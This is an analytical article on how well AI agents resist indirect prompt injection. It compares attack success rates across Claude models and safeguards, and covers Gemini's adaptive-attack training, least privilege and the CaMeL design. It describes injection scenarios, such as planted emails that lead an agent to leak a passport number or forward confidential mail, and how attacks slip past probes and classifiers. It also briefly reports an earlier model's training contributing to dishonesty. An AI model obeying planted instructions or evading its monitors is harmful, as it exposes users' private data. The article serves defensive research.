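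The table gives results for models that reason in writing before they act, which Anthropic calls thinking. The first two columns are without safeguards.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments broken | Attempts, earlier safeguards | Attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% | – |
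| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% | – | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 7.0% | – | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 8.5% | – | 0% |

Opus 5 is much more resistant than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but that improvement explains almost none of the fall from 0.5% to zero in the share of attempts that succeeded with safeguards. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 auto mode as well, only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded.

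The safeguards also helped some models far more than others, cutting the success rate about sixtyfold for Opus 4.8 but only by half for Sonnet 4.6. Of the first four models, Mythos Preview was the most resistant without safeguards and Opus 4.8 was the most resistant with them, so a developer choosing between these two needs to know which protections the finished product will have. The first two columns are the relevant ones for someone who connects a Claude model to their own tools without equivalent safeguards.

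With no successful attacks in 129 environments, the true share of similar environments that an attacker could break in ten attempts could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). More importantly, the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.8 card that attacks transferred this way may miss weaknesses specific to other models. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but for Opus 5 with auto mode it is closer to a static one. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect until someone designed attacks for them. The browser results also don't include a count of the legitimate actions that auto mode blocked.

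### Capability and resistance

Mythos 5 is a more capable model than Sonnet 5, yet without safeguards the browser attacks succeeded against it about 32 times as often. It also did much worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Other tests rank the models differently. These are the success rates without safeguards and with thinking:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
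| Browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 3.7% |
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 0.56% |
| Graphical computer use, per attempt | 7.14% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 0.54% |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Sonnet 5 ranks first in the browser and last on Gray Swan's attacks. No single number describes how resistant a model is, so a developer needs the figure for the kind of work the agent will do. Thinking also has no consistent effect. It made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser (31.5% with thinking, 17.8% without) but harder in coding (7.03% with, 17.44% without).

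The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts per scenario. The average success rate can hide one very vulnerable scenario. Against Opus 5 in computer use, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 times, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. Within that scenario, the attack worked roughly once in 13 attempts.

The Gray Swan row comes from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against any other model tested. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.5%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. OpenAI reported 27.0% for Sol on a different set of Gray Swan attacks. The gap between Sol's two results is a reason not to compare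 Opus 5's 2.0% with OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Resistance can also decline from one release to the next. Opus 4.8 was mostly worse than Opus 4.7 on tests outside the browser. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, up from 2.34%, and 7.14% of the time in computer use, up from 0.46%. Opus 4.8 looked better in the browser (31.5% against 40.0%), but the red-teamers had tailored those attacks to Opus 4.7.

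A trade-off during training may explain the decline. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Anthropic dropped a training component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents because it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour in Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suggests that this change caused the decline. That is plausible, but no published experiment tests it, and dealing with hostile agents in business is not quite the same task as ignoring instructions on a web page. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as a better compromise between robustness and false positives.

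Anthropic also wrote that safeguards brought Opus 4.8 back in line with Opus 4.7. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* doubts this, and the figures partly support the doubt. In coding, Opus 4.8 with safeguards (2.09%) was about as resistant as Opus 4.7 without them (2.34%), but Opus 4.7 with safeguards reached 0.43%. In computer use, safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 only to 5.11%, more than ten times the rate for Opus 4.7 without them.

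Resisting injections and refusing harmful requests are separate skills in these models too. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests as a coding agent, about the same as Opus 4.8 (89.4%), although Shade's coding attacks succeeded about 13 times less often against Opus 5. The gain in injection resistance did not come with more refusals of legitimate work in this comparison, as both Opus models helped with 99.8% of the permitted security requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more malicious requests (92.4%) but helped with only 91.6% of the permitted ones.

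*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September models, reports better resistance to indirect injection, while the rest of agentic safety held steady. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards deal mainly with what users ask for, so they don't make Fable more resistant to injection than Mythos. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in the previous generation, attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.8% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5.

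### Gemini and attackers that adapt

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about capability and static tests a year earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes automated, adaptive attackers that the company runs against successive versions of Gemini. In the central scenario, a user asks the agent to deal with email, and a planted message is meant to make the agent send the attacker private information, such as a passport number.

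Several simple defences, such as marking untrusted text, looked effective against fixed attacks but became much less effective once attackers adapted to them. The team also warns that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure, partly because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better.

Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on realistic scenarios containing injections generated by Google's automated attackers. The training target was the correct response to the user's original request, so the model learned to ignore the injected text and continue with the task. This lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks without a significant loss of general ability, but a considerable share of attacks still succeeded. Combining this training with a written warning in the prompt gave better protection than training alone. Such a warning adds almost no overhead, but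 it depends on the model following it, which training can encourage.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* presents training the model to resist attacks as one layer of defence, alongside system-level safeguards and separate models that detect malicious instructions. Google says it aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to identify. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

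### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Security engineers object to all these percentages because an attacker looks for the cases where the defense fails and can repeat them. Anthropic points out in the Opus 5 card that one planted page can attack every agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents visited a page whose attack worked 0.2% of the time, it would hijack about 200 of them. A bank would not accept a payment system that followed a stranger's instructions once in 500 cases, even if the older system had done so once in 20.

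The alternative is to assume that someone will eventually deceive the model, and to design the system to limit the resulting harm. The oldest way to do this is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers meeting requests needs to read the mailbox and save drafts. If it has no tool for sending or forwarding mail, the planted instruction to forward confidential mail can't succeed, however persuasive it is. Anthropic's October 2024 advice to limit an agent's access to data and websites follows the same principle. The company considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so removing either ability greatly reduces the danger.

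Least privilege works less well when the task needs the dangerous tool. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a design that handles some of these cases by separating planning from reading. For example, a user might ask the assistant to find the email in which Anna proposes a meeting and reply to accept the time.

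1. One language model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: search for Anna's message, extract the proposed time, send a reply to Anna.
2. A second language model reads the message and extracts the time. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the message can't make it send anything.
3. An ordinary program executes the plan. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
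4. Before each tool call, the program compares this record with a security policy. It might block the call, or ask the user, if text from a confidential email were about to go to an outside address.

The planted text can still corrupt the data. It might make the second model extract the wrong time, and Anna would then receive a wrong reply. But it can't add a step that forwards other emails, because the first model wrote the plan before the second model read the message. This protection depends on the plan, the policies and the record of permissions being right, not on how well either model recognises an attack.

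CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a larger loss than SecAlign's revised recipe or RAISED caused on most models, though neither of those methods can offer a guarantee. The loss is probably greater when the user can't specify the task in advance. If the user asks the system to do whatever the landlord's email says, the email has to influence the plan. Tasks in AgentDyn have the same problem because the next step often depends on what a tool returns. Someone must also write the policies, and users who are asked about every unusual address will soon start approving them without checking.

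### Whether layers fail together

Anthropic addresses small failure rates by layering defences. In auto mode, an attack has to get past both the probes that check incoming data and the classifier that checks outgoing actions. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get through. The company also argues that its tests exaggerate the danger, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

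The multiplication holds only if the layers miss different attacks. Text that reads like routine business mail might fool the model and the probe for the same reason, and the classifier might also rate the requested action as routine. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. For Mythos 5, the attack success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts with probes, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The counts are small, but they suggest that most attacks that deceive Mythos 5 can also get past its probes.

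The browser figures can't show how much the second layer adds. When auto mode replaced the earlier safeguards, successful attacks against Opus 4.8 with thinking fell from 0.5% of attempts to 0.08%, while the number of successes without thinking rose from zero to one. To measure the classifier's value, Anthropic would have to test the probes and the classifier separately, with an attacker who knows about both.

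Probes and classifiers sit outside the model, but they are learned systems that estimate whether something is dangerous, so a good enough disguise can get a dangerous action past them too. Withholding a permission blocks the action however well it is disguised, but it also blocks legitimate uses of that permission, most of which a classifier can let through.

Training and fixed limits can support each other. Zhou and colleagues found that their trained agent completed far more tasks under ProGent's restrictions than an untrained one did. A developer of an email assistant could let the trained model read and draft freely, but require the user's approval before it sends mail to a new address, because a mistake there can't be undone.
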